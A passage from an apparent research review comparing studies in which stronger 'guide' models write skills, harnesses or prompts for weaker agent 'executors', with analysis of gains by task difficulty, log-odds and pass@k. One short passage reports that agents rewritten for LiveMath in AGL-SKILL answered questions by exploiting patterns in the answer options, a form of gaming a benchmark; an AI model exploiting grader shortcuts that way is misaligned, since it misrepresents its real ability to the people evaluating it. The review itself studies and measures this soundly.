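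Still, the finding shows that missing information was usually not the only problem, and *SkillForgeBench* supports this. With the skill in its prompt or files, Haiku 4.5 met 63.1 percent of the requirements about how to do the work, compared with 87.9 percent for Opus 4.8. When an advisor gave advice during the task, a large share of the failures also involved agents not using it.

Models can also fail to use what they have learned in training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict what would happen after each action, using records of their own attempts and no reward for finishing a task. On τ²-bench, the customer service test, the training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 31.9 to 38.8 percent, and a 30-billion-parameter model also improved. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the three, struggled to turn the training into better decisions.

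The paper suggests that a model needs enough reasoning ability before such knowledge helps. Whether a model has enough must depend on the task, because the same training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 13.0 to 32.6 percent on the simpler household chores of ALFWorld. The weakest model may also have had poorer material to learn from, since 43.2 percent of its own actions were invalid. Knowledge stored in a model's weights also differs from a written procedure, so this evidence is only an analogy for how agents use skills.

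### Who rewrites the skill

If the wording of a skill partly causes the failures, better wording should help weak executors. Yang and colleagues tested this by having different models rewrite the 103 skills. Each guide saw the task, the skill and the executor's list of tools, but no logs or results. It also received fixed instructions based on the four failure types, such as to state which names are callable tools and to end with a check of the saved file. The team threw out rewrites that leaked the answer.

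| Executor's score (out of 100) | Qwen3.6-flash | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 52.9 | 2.9 | 32.3 | 29.4 |
| Original skill, rerun later | 52.3 | 10.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Rewritten by the executor itself | 47.6 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.3 | 13.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.2 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Rewritten by GLM-5.3 | 62.6 | 13.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
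| Rewritten by Kimi K3 | 61.6 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 38.7 |

This supports the claim that more capable guides write better guidance, at least when the gap in capability is wide. For every executor, the rewrites by each of the four strong guides worked better than the executor's own. The selection of tasks can't easily explain that, because all the rewrites were tested on the same 103 tasks. But no weak model rewrote skills for a different executor, so we can't tell whether the weak models write poor guidance for everyone or have trouble seeing their own weaknesses.

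Among the strong guides, capability was a poor predictor of how useful the rewrites were. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks slightly above Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but its rewrites were the least useful of the four. The 5-point difference comes from single runs, and rerunning the original skills moved the mean by 2 points. Compared with that rerun, Sol's rewrites improved the mean by only about 2 points.

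The instructions given to the guide also mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with one sentence asking Kimi K3 to make the skill work for all models, its rewrites scored 5.1 to 6.0 points lower, depending on the executor. More than half of Kimi K3's average gain therefore came from the added instructions, which the researchers had developed with help from Claude Opus 5.

Weak models did much better once they could see what had gone wrong. In a second experiment, each executor revised its own skill over five rounds, after reading the log and test output from its latest attempt. With the same instructions, the three weak models ended at a mean of 38.6, level with the score from Kimi K3's single rewrite, which it made without seeing results. However, the weak models were revising a skill for the same task they would try again. One successful version named the exact spreadsheet cells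 to fill in, which would be no use in another workbook.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave the guide a strong agent's and a weak agent's logs from the same tasks. They started from published skills that already helped a strong model, but in six of eight tests those skills left weaker models worse off than having no skill. With Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, for example, GPT-5.4 gained 8.5 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 8.5. Choosing skills that work for the strong model biases this comparison too, but it doesn't explain why weaker models so often did worse than with no skill.

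Lan and colleagues suspected that the strong agent was supplying steps the skill left out. In one run, a weak agent saw that a workbook recalculated without errors but never reopened it to check the edited cells. GPT-5.4 compared the strong and weak agents' logs and added missing steps, such as this check, to the skill. GPT-5.4-mini's score then rose from 39.5 to 51.5 percent. GPT-4.1-mini used a version written for it, and its score rose from 25.5 to 48.5 percent.

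Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 also improved when it used the version written for GPT-5.4-mini. Its score rose from 67.5 to 81.3 percent, a slightly larger gain than the smaller model's. Evidently it had sometimes been skipping some of those steps too. So the original skill may have been incomplete for strong and weak models alike, rather than too advanced for weak ones.

*SkillCraft* (2026) argues that the model that writes a skill matters more than the model that executes it. Skills written by Claude cut token use by 54 to 81 percent for every model that ran them, though these savings don't show that the models succeeded more often. The executor also mattered a great deal in some of the results. With skills written by Gemini, Claude used 69.2 percent fewer tokens, while Gemini used only 14.8 percent fewer.

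### Rules that get in a strong model's way

Guidance can also fail by replacing a good plan with a worse one. In *GREP*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked two models to furnish ten rooms with a fixed set of objects, either freely or through one of four existing design pipelines, which are programs that apply handwritten rules to guide and adjust the model's layout. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored the rooms out of 100 on criteria such as whether objects collided and whether people could use the furniture.

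| Overall score | No pipeline | LayoutGPT | LayoutVLM | DirectLayout | SceneWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.2 | 31.0 | 54.5 | 44.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

Of the four pipelines, two raised GPT-4.1's score by up to 14.3 points, one lowered it, and one made no real difference. All four lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, by 4.0 to 16.2 points. In one dining room, Sol placed the chairs around a round table when it worked alone but in two straight rows when it used LayoutGPT.

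Ten rooms are a small test, and Sol, as the judge, may be biased toward its own unaided designs. A second judge, Claude Fable 5, ranked six scenes from the study's open-space tests in nearly the same order, but that check was too small to rule out bias. The 4-point loss could be noise, but the 16-point loss is harder to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who upgrades the model inside an old harness. Upgrading still raised scores, since Sol with its worst pipeline scored higher than GPT-4.1 with its best.

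*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) attributes such losses to a lack of headroom. A harness helps a model recover from failures, and when few remain, it can disturb answers the model would have got right. Sol still had almost 22 points to gain in Cao and colleagues' test, so a lack of headroom can't be the full explanation. The pipelines' rules may have been worse than Sol's own judgment. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) similarly found that a good prompt for GPT-4o was not necessarily good for GPT-5, because added structure can interfere with a stronger model's reasoning.

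Guidance can help very strong models when it contains something they lack. In *AgentAssemble* (2026), a system improved a skill for building 3D objects with moving parts, using GPT-6.1 Sol as the only executor. The finished skill then produced similar gains for four different executors. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the four with and without the skill, went from passing 43.3 percent of the tests to 71.7 percent. Unlike the room pipelines, which date from 2023 to 2025, this skill had been tested repeatedly with a leading 2026 model.

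## Where on the difficulty scale the gains fall

Testing whether a better guide helps at every difficulty requires sorting the results from easy tasks to hard. The sorted results are easy to misread, because even an improvement that helps every task equally will look uneven.

### How an equal improvement looks

A simple model gives the agent an ability and each task a difficulty, both on one scale:

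chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ruan and his coauthors fitted to benchmark scores. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose that a new model or a good skill raises its ability by 1 on every task:

| Success before | Success after | Gain (points) | Normalized gain | Change in log-odds |
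|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 | 8% | +1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | +1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 62% | +1 |

In percentage points, the improvement seems to favor medium tasks. In normalized gain, it seems to favor easy ones. Someone who looked at ratios would conclude that it favored the hard task, where success became two and a half times as likely. The last column uses the log-odds, which in this model is simply ability minus difficulty:

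log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success

If guidance helps more at one difficulty than at another, the change in log-odds should differ between them. Lin and colleagues' strongest executors gained less by this measure too. On SWE-bench Verified, guidance raised the log-odds of success by about 0.88 for Qwen3-235B but only 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the flattening of the success curve near 100% doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't explain the smaller gains from strong starting harnesses in HarnessOpt-Bench.

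A weakness of the conversion is that a difficulty level usually mixes easier and harder tasks. If an agent has a 5 percent chance on half of a level's tasks and a 95 percent chance on the rest, it passes 50 percent overall. Raising its log-odds of passing each task by 1 lifts the overall rate only to 55.3 percent, a change of 0.21 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra's mostly all-or-nothing results on ShellBench suggest that real levels may often be like this. Small differences between levels on the log-odds scale therefore don't mean much.

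### A skill library on AppWorld

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a skill library at three levels of difficulty. Its main benchmark was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. The challenge split has 417 tasks, and the published scores are consistent with 72 tasks at level 1, 150 at level 2 and 195 at level 3.

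The library came from ACE, an earlier system that turns an agent's experience on practice tasks into short rules. For GPT-5.1 it held 103 rules, and the agent saw all of them on every task. To curate the library, Wang and colleagues ran the agent twelve times on each of 15 other practice tasks, with a random selection of rules each time. They used the results to calculate each rule's guidance gain on each task, then rewrote, merged or removed rules based on those gains. They also added five templates. Before each test task, the system dropped the rules that had hurt performance on the most similar practice tasks, usually five or six.

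| Pass rate without → with skills (%), and change in log-odds | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, uncurated | 69.4 → 80.6 (+0.60) | 50.0 → 44.0 (−0.24) | 48.2 → 43.1 (−0.21) |
| GPT-5.1, curated | 69.4 → 88.9 (+1.26) | 50.0 → 68.7 (+0.78) | 48.2 → 71.3 (+0.98) |
| DeepSeek-V3, uncurated | 61.1 → 77.8 (+0.80) | 45.3 → 61.3 (+0.65) | 43.1 → 59.0 (+0.64) |
| DeepSeek-V3, curated | 61.1 → 86.1 (+1.37) | 45.3 → 72.7 (+1.17) | 43.1 → 60.5 (+0.71) |
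| GPT-4.1, curated | 79.2 → 75.0 (−0.24) | 43.3 → 61.3 (+0.73) | 45.1 → 62.1 (+0.69) |

The uncurated library helped GPT-5.1 on easy tasks (level 1) and hurt it on the others. No choice of scale can turn a gain into a loss, so the curve doesn't explain this reversal, but chance could. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the library's effect at level 1 differs from its effect at the other two levels by about two standard errors, which is borderline. DeepSeek-V3 gained at every level from a library made in the same way.

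Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to rules that don't fit the task. A rule to read every page of search results is essential for comparing products, but it wastes steps when the agent already knows which item to buy. In one task, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that fit a small countertop. It failed with the full library and succeeded after the system removed two irrelevant rules, one of them about checking playback on Spotify.

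They also write that rules for complicated purchases use up the step limit on simple tasks. If that explained the losses, GPT-5.1 should have done worse at level 1, but it improved there. Perhaps harder tasks run closer to the 40-step limit, so each unnecessary check does more harm. The losses may also come from unfamiliar tasks. On AppWorld's normal split, whose tasks are more like the practice tasks, the same library didn't lower GPT-5.1's score at any level.

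The curated version raised all three of GPT-5.1's scores. Level 3 gained the most in points and level 1 the most in log-odds, so which level benefited most depends on the scale. But the reported scores can't all be right, because the paper's overall score, 66.4 percent, is lower than the score at every level. If the overall score and the first two levels are correct, level 3 would be 56.4 percent, a change of only 0.33. The paper's conclusion that curation is most valuable on the hardest tasks relies heavily on the level 3 score.

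The other two models' scores are internally consistent, but they show opposite trends. The curated library helped DeepSeek-V3 less as tasks got harder, while it helped GPT-4.1 at levels 2 and 3 and slightly hurt it at level 1. The levels are a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-4.1 without skills did a little better at level 3 than at level 2.

### When hard means more of the same

*SkillCraft* defines difficulty more clearly. An easy task might require three tool calls for each of three cat breeds, and a hard one five calls for each of five breeds. The agent can save a sequence of calls as a short program and run it again on the next item.

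Skills helped the mid-range models most on hard tasks. Of the 21 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 9 without skills and 15 with them, DeepSeek-R1 went from 11 to 15, and GLM-4.7 went from 12 to 15. Across the three models, the success rate rose by 8 percentage points on easy tasks, 10 on medium tasks and 21 on hard tasks.

The gain was larger on hard tasks partly because these models already passed 76 percent of the easy tasks but only 51 percent of the hard ones, and the same change in log-odds raises a pass rate more when it starts near 50 percent. A uniform improvement of 0.57 in log-odds would have produced the same total number of extra successes, with gains of about 9 percentage points on easy tasks and 14 on hard ones. The remaining 7 points on hard tasks are about four attempts out of 63. Log-odds rose by 0.50 on easy tasks, 0.44 on medium and 0.88 on hard, but with so few hard tasks,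 the larger rise there could easily be due to chance.

The weakest model, Kimi K2 Thinking, didn't benefit on hard tasks at all, going from 8 successes to 7. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 20 of the 21 hard tasks with or without skills, but its average cost on them fell from $1.46 to $0.40. GPT-5.2 saved 77 or 78 percent of its costs at every level. In dollars that is worth more on hard tasks, which cost twice as much to begin with. (These averages cover only tasks that the model completed both ways.)

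A saved procedure obviously helps when a task is hard because it repeats the same steps many times, but there is little reason to expect the same benefit when the difficulty is that nobody has told the agent what to look for.

In one *SkillCraft* test, models used each other's skills on eight hard tasks, and all four executors completed every task with Claude's skills. That fits the idea that a good guide matters on hard tasks, but the test had no easy tasks, so it can't show whether the choice of guide matters more as tasks get harder.

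Skills saved on easier tasks may also help with harder ones. Gemini 3 Pro passed 16 of the 21 hard tasks with no skills, 19 with skills it had saved on easy tasks, and all 21 with skills it had saved on the hard tasks themselves. The last result is close to a second try at the same test, so the 19 is more interesting, though it is a gain of only three tasks.

### One skill per task or one per step

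In *SkillCraft*, the repeated steps make it fairly clear what to save. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) studied the more common situation in which the agent must decide what to save. It tested eleven models on AppWorld's challenge split, office work (OfficeBench) and data analysis (KramaBench). One version of the agent worked through each task in a single run and wrote one skill covering the whole task. The other split the task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each. Both versions stored skills either as text or as code.

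| Average effect of skills (points) | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| One skill per subtask | +1.9 | +0.5 |

The three benchmarks have eight difficulty levels between them. Skills written for whole tasks lowered success at nearly every level, while skills written for subtasks raised it at most of them. For subtask skills stored as text, the exceptions were the easiest level of OfficeBench (−1.9 points) and the hard level of KramaBench (−0.4), and neither loss is distinguishable from zero. Whether a skill helped therefore depended largely on its form and little on difficulty.

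The two versions of the agent also work differently, so Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the other agent's skills. With two of the models, it scored an average of 9.9 points higher than with its own skills, so the advantage evidently comes from the text of the skills. One reason may be that two tasks seldom match from beginning to end but often share a step, such as logging in or finding a contact.

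The worst result came from GPT-OSS-120B, which passed 27.3 percent of the AppWorld tasks with no skills and 1.0 percent with whole-task skills stored as code. With these skills, it stopped within two steps in 69 percent of the tasks because it called the saved program once and treated the task as complete.

These averages hide large differences between models, since they combine small models that pass almost nothing on AppWorld with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passes 68 percent. At AppWorld's level 3, the average score across all versions was 8 percent. A skill that helped every model equally would add few points there.

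### New problems or the same ones more often

An agent whose success rate rises from 40 to 50 percent may have learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or it may now succeed more often on problems it used to solve occasionally. *Elicitation or Expansion?* calls the first kind of gain expansion and the second elicitation, and separates them by running the agent many times on every task.

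Two measures are needed. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate for a single attempt. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a task with a success rate of *p*, if the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 128 attempts, even a task with a 1 percent success rate has a 72 percent chance of being solved once. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50 percent on both measures. Another that solves every task one time in ten scores 10 percent on pass@1 and almost 100 on pass@128. In practice, researchers make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and work out the chance that *k* attempts drawn from those *n* would include a success:

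pass@*k* for one task = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

In the study, Claude Opus 5 rewrote harnesses for weaker executors. The clearest case of elicitation comes from LawBench, where GPT-OSS-20B has to name the criminal charges in a legal case. This is not quite agent work, because the model only answers a question. The new harness raised pass@1 from 18.9 to 44.0 percent, but pass@64 only from 53 to 56. With the new harness, the model solved 49 of the 53 cases it had solved at least once with the old one, plus 7 new ones. Those 49 cases accounted for more than four fifths of the pass@1 gain.

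Qwen3-8B was the executor on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The benchmark labels 41 of the 300 test questions hard. With the original harness, the model solved 29 of these at least once in 128 attempts. With two optimized harnesses, it solved 29 or 30. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 32 with the original harness.

In one version of the experiment, which allowed more searches per attempt, the optimized harness beat the original on hard questions at pass@1 but fell behind it at pass@128. If the optimized harness had raised the chance of success on every question, it would also have raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. It must therefore have made success more likely on some hard questions and less likely on others. With 41 questions, though, each one is worth 2.4 points, so the gap at pass@128 may come from only one or two questions.

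The researchers then tried to fix this by giving hard questions more weight while Opus 5 rewrote the harness. Single-attempt success on hard questions rose from 56.9 to 59.3 percent, almost level with Qwen3-32B, but the number of hard questions solved at least once stayed at 30.

A harness can let the executor solve new problems by changing what it sees. One HotpotQA question required finding the producer of the film *Blow Out* and then looking him up. The original harness searched for the whole question again and never retrieved the page about him in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for his name, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. Something similar may have happened on AppWorld, where optimized harnesses raised the number of hard tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once from 52 of 63 to between 56 and 58. However, the original harness also reached 58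 when run at high reasoning effort.

On the hard tasks of each benchmark, switching to a larger model or allowing more reasoning raised the single-attempt success rate by more than the optimized harness did. Across all HotpotQA questions, however, GPT-OSS-20B with its own optimized harness solved 89.0 percent at least once, while the six times larger GPT-OSS-120B solved 85.3 percent with the original harness. On hard questions, none of the 40 harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for Qwen3-8B in one run raised its success rate to that of Qwen3-32B, at any number of attempts.

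Some gains that look like better problem solving come only from formatting. Under HotpotQA's usual exact-match grading, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B. When asked which of two dogs is larger, Qwen3-32B replied in a full sentence that the Siberian Husky is larger, but the grader accepted only the breed's name. The researchers loosened the grading before comparing the models. Under the original rule, a harness could have raised the score just by shortening the answers.

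How much pass@128 matters depends on the use. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight needs it to work the first time, so all of the benefit to them comes from elicitation. Pass@128 matters more to a company that can check answers automatically and keep the right one, or that trains a model on the model's own successful attempts.

### New models on hard tasks

New releases may bring larger gains on hard tasks, as bigger models do. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 estimate by METR, a research organization, that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If difficulty grows with the logarithm of a task's length, steady doubling means that agents gain a fixed amount of ability at regular intervals.

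Under the simple model, successive steps of 1 would raise the success rate on a task from 5 percent to 12.5, then 28, 51, 74 and 89. Someone watching only that task would see slow progress, then fast progress, then slow progress again, even though the language model had improved by the same amount each time. Success rates on easier tasks would have risen fastest at an earlier step.

Few studies publish results by difficulty for successive releases, but Wang and colleagues' AppWorld scores allow this comparison for three OpenAI models, all run without skills or extended reasoning. The overall score on the challenge split was 50.4 percent for GPT-4.1 and 52.5 percent for GPT-5.1. The score fell by 10 points on level 1 and rose by 7 points on level 2 and 3 points on level 3, but all of these changes could be noise.

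GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, scored 81.1 percent. Its published scores by level fit three equal groups of 139 tasks instead of AppWorld's real levels, so they aren't comparable with the older models' scores. But GPT-5.4 failed only 79 tasks in total, so even if all of them were at level 2 or 3, it passed 77 percent of the 345 tasks at those levels, compared with 49 percent for GPT-5.1.

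The new model therefore gained at least 28 points on the harder tasks. The curated skills raised GPT-5.1's score on the same tasks by 13 or 21 points (the paper gives conflicting figures). This agrees with the finding that a better model helps more than better guidance when tasks are hard.

The comparison assumes that Wang and colleagues scored both models in the same way, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. The paper also reports a second score that is supposed to give partial credit, so it should never be lower than the main score. For GPT-5.4 it is higher, but for GPT-5.1 it is more than 20 points lower.

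Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of further training in their own experiment. They started with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, in a harness that lets it work on part of a problem separately and keep only a summary. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.2 to 58.0 percent. The benchmark has 500 bugs, each with an estimate of how long a person would need to fix it. Of these, 194 would take up to 15 minutes, 261 would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 would take longer. Scores rose in all three groups, and they report much larger gains on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones.

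They found the same on BrowseComp-Plus, where the overall score rose from 42.0 to 62.0 percent. They had run an agent eight times on each question, and counted a question as easy if the agent solved it at least seven times and hard if it never did. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so it explains a small gain on the easy questions more readily than a large gain on the hard ones. Training may really have helped more with the hard questions. It taught the model to manage long jobs, which is a likely source of trouble on those questions. The trained model also wrote much more on them, about 160,000 tokens of answers and reasoning compared with 100,000 early in training.

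The tests for hard coding tasks may also reject correct work. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, search SWE-bench Verified for tests that check for something the task description never mentions. In one task, a form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. A fix passes the test only if the form then returns exactly "0-0-0", a requirement missing from the bug report.

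The two models agreed that 23 percent of the tasks have tests like this. The share rose with difficulty, reaching 85 percent among the tasks that none of the 30 best agents had solved. On average, those agents passed 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. When Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests, 61 percent of 2,186 previously rejected fixes passed. Some of those fixes may be wrong, since a loosened test can also let bad work through. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that had no flaws, 29 percent of the rejected fixes passed.

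Overly strict tests make progress on hard tasks look smaller than it is, and converting scores to log-odds doesn't correct for this. If the tests for half of the hard tasks reject every correct fix, and a new model raises the true success rate on hard tasks from 50 to 73 percent, the benchmark would show a rise from 25 to 36.5 percent. The measured gain would be half the real gain in points and a little over half in log-odds. A new model could therefore improve as much on hard tasks as on easy ones and still appear to improve less on the hard ones.

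## Why the studies disagree

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, seven guides finished within 3.1 points of each other on every benchmark. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the best guide beat the worst by 12 to 26 points. Both results can be right because the guides had different jobs in the two studies, but anyone choosing a model to write guidance needs to know why the results differed. The table compares the main studies that changed the guide and kept the executors the same.

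| Study | What the guide wrote | Evidence it saw | How far it could search | Executors | Guides | Did better models guide better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | A skill | One example task, sometimes its own attempts or a teacher's hints | One to three drafts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Six, from small to large Claude and Gemini models | From small to medium, then no further |
| Huang and colleagues | A skill | The executor's logs | Fixed steps, no testing | Six | Five, including Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-5.4 | No |
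| Lin and colleagues | Skills; on MCP-Atlas also the prompt and memory | Logs, scores and the grader's feedback | One round of edits per batch | Three, or six for some guides | Seven, from Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6 | Only on MCP-Atlas |
| *Evolving to Match Capabilities* | A rewritten skill | No logs or results | One rewrite | Three weak models | Each executor itself and four strong models | Yes, but not among the strong ones |
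| Chong and colleagues | A plan for the next version of a program | Reports on the current version | One plan at a time | Two weaker models | Each executor itself and a stronger model | Yes |
| *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* | A harness | Failures sorted by software | Fixed steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hardly (1.4 points) |
| Ursekar and colleagues | A whole harness | Logs and scores | Free, within a test budget | One per task, then two more | Five recent models | Yes, at the top and bottom |
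| Evo-Bench | A whole harness | Test results | Free, up to 20 rounds | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nine, from Gemma-4-31B to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, loosely |
| *TasteVal* | Designs for experiments | The result of each experiment | Many rounds | One coding agent | Successive leading models | Yes |

The range of models used as guides can't explain why the studies disagree. Lin and colleagues found little difference in the quality of guidance from models ranging from a 9-billion-parameter model to Claude Opus 4.6, while HarnessOpt-Bench found large differences even though its guides were all recent models near the frontier.

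### Freedom to edit and freedom to search

On two of the three benchmarks, Lin and colleagues' guides could edit only skills, while those in HarnessOpt-Bench could rewrite almost the whole program. Writing code may require more capability than writing skills. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) supports this with evidence from a related task, improving the code that trains a model. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could edit the code freely, it failed to produce valid code in 87 to 94 percent of trials. When it only had to choose settings within fixed limits, it did about as well as a tiny Qwen model. Flash-Lite also wrote the best spreadsheet skills in Huang and colleagues' study, where it only had to write text.

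*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* counts against this explanation, because its guides also wrote harnesses and performed almost equally well. But those guides followed fixed steps, while the guides in HarnessOpt-Bench and Evo-Bench chose what to test and when to stop.

Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, separated these two kinds of freedom. Three guides each improved a text skill for the same executor, Qwen3.5-4B. In one condition, the guides worked inside SkillOpt, a program that decides which attempts to examine, limits the size of each edit and keeps only edits that raise the score. In the other, the guides made all these decisions themselves. The tests were LiveMath, which has multiple-choice questions about theorems, and SearchQA, in which the executor answers questions from web snippets.

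| Executor's score (%) with skills by | LiveMath, fixed steps | LiveMath, free search | SearchQA, fixed steps | SearchQA, free search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.6 | No valid action | 65.8 | No valid action |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9 | 49.2 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 72.2 | 75.1 |

Replacing the 27B model with GPT-5.5 as the guide added 16.1 and 7.1 points on the two tests under free search, but 2.4 and 0.6 under fixed steps. The guides wrote the same kind of text in both conditions, so the gap between guides can be wide even when they aren't editing a whole program. A company with a mid-sized guide would have done better with the fixed steps on both tests.

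Each score comes from a single run. Counting only the random error from which questions were in the test, the difference between 7.1 and 0.6 is about 2.7 standard errors, and the difference between 16.1 and 2.4 is about 1.6. LiveMath may also reward a shortcut, so SearchQA is the better evidence. In *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026), coding agents rewrote another agent for LiveMath, and most of the rewritten agents answered some questions using only patterns in how the answer options were built.

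In Zhong and colleagues' results, skills written by the small, medium and large Claude models led to nearly equal scores with teacher feedback. With Skill Creator, a more structured procedure, larger models' skills led to higher scores. These results don't fit a simple rule that more structure reduces the differences between models' guidance.

### Repeated trial with feedback

The chance to test guidance and try again may not explain why better models pull ahead in some studies but not others. Lin and colleagues' guides also saw new results after every batch, and the HarnessOpt-Bench guides requested only 8 of a possible 200 evaluations in the median run, though these were large and used 83 percent of the permitted attempts.

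Feedback clearly affects how good the guidance is. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), agents scored 16.9 percent with no skills, 11.5 with skills written in one pass, and 22.1 with skills revised after a teacher's comments on batches of tasks. Zhong and colleagues extended two of their methods to four rounds on office tasks. Scores kept rising with a teacher's feedback, but with the guide's own reviews they rose briefly and then fell sharply. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* reports that on two of its three benchmarks, skills rewritten thirty times without feedback were about as useful as no skills.

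The number of rounds of rewriting seems to matter much less than the information each rewrite is based on. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) studied the short descriptions that tell an agent when to use a skill. One rewrite based on all the recorded errors scored within 0.2 percent of the result from ten rounds. In Tsui and colleagues' experiment, runs with a $25 budget scored only 3 points higher on average than runs with a $5 budget.

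Detailed feedback may narrow the gap between stronger and weaker guides. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini improve prompts for the same executor, and varied how much feedback the guides saw. On HotpotQA, the two guides' prompts scored 68.2 and 68.5 percent when the guides could inspect individual failures. When they saw only the total score, GPT-5's prompt still reached 66.8 percent, but GPT-4.1 Mini kept the original prompt, which scored 39.3 percent. On the other three benchmarks, hiding the details changed the gap by less than 2 points, so the evidence for this effect comes from one benchmark.

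Dumitrescu and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 could do without the details because it already had knowledge of this kind of task. It did need them on a calendar-scheduling task from their employer, the software company UiPath. There, GPT-5's prompt raised the agent's score from 51.4 to 71.1 percent when GPT-5 was given the failures, but lowered it to 36.1 percent when GPT-5 was given only totals.

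A guide's own ability matters more when it has to judge the work without outside feedback. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 mini alone solved only 62.5 percent of a set of hard math problems, and its comments were too unreliable to improve GPT-5's answers. Lin and colleagues' guides had the grader's feedback and didn't need to judge the work themselves, which may have helped the small guides perform about as well as the larger ones. Access to feedback doesn't explain the HarnessOpt-Bench results, because the guides there also had test results and still differed widely.

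### Room left by the starting harness

Any guide looks more effective when it is measured against a poor starting point. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) gives an example from a test called AutoBench. Two improvement procedures added 18.3 and 19.4 points when they started from the three words "Solve the task" and 5.6 and 4.2 points when they started from a skill that a person had written. All four runs ended between 41 and 45 percent.

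Ursekar and colleagues' tests show how this affects the gap between guides, because the same five models worked from every starting harness. The gaps below are calculated from their published gains, averaged over the coding harnesses and converted to points.

| Starting harness | Its score (%) | Best guide minus worst guide (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA: stub | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| GAIA: OpenCode | 47.5 | 12.4 |
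| GAIA: research agent | 59.6 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench: stub | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench: simple loop | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench: OpenCode | 38.0 | 1.5 |

When the guides start from the strongest initial harness on each benchmark, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points on one and 1.5 on the other. The 1.5-point gap is smaller than any in Lin and colleagues' supposedly flat result. Much of the conflict may therefore come from giving the HarnessOpt-Bench guides such basic harnesses to improve. The Terminal-Bench stub is an exception, perhaps because all five models could build a working agent there but none built a very good one.

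Even when an agent has room to improve, a better guide has an advantage only if some of the remaining faults are hard for a weaker guide to find or fix. In Lin and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B had plenty of room to improve on software bugs and gained a lot from every guide, but its results with the best and worst guides were only 5 points apart.

### What the executor can use

If an executor ignores its instructions, all guides will look equally useless. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues ran the finished harnesses with other executors. On OfficeQA, the best and worst guides differed by 0.40 in normalized gain with the original executor and by 0.38 with Grok Build 0.1, but by only 0.13 with GPT-5.4 mini. The guides and harnesses were the same each time, so the executor alone can hide most of a difference between guides.

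In Lin and colleagues' study, executors' failure to follow guidance probably didn't hide a large difference between guides. The best executor, Claude Opus 4.6, usually followed the skills it loaded, yet its scores with the seven guides differed by at most 2.6 points on software bugs, 3.0 on MCP-Atlas and 4.7 on SkillsBench.

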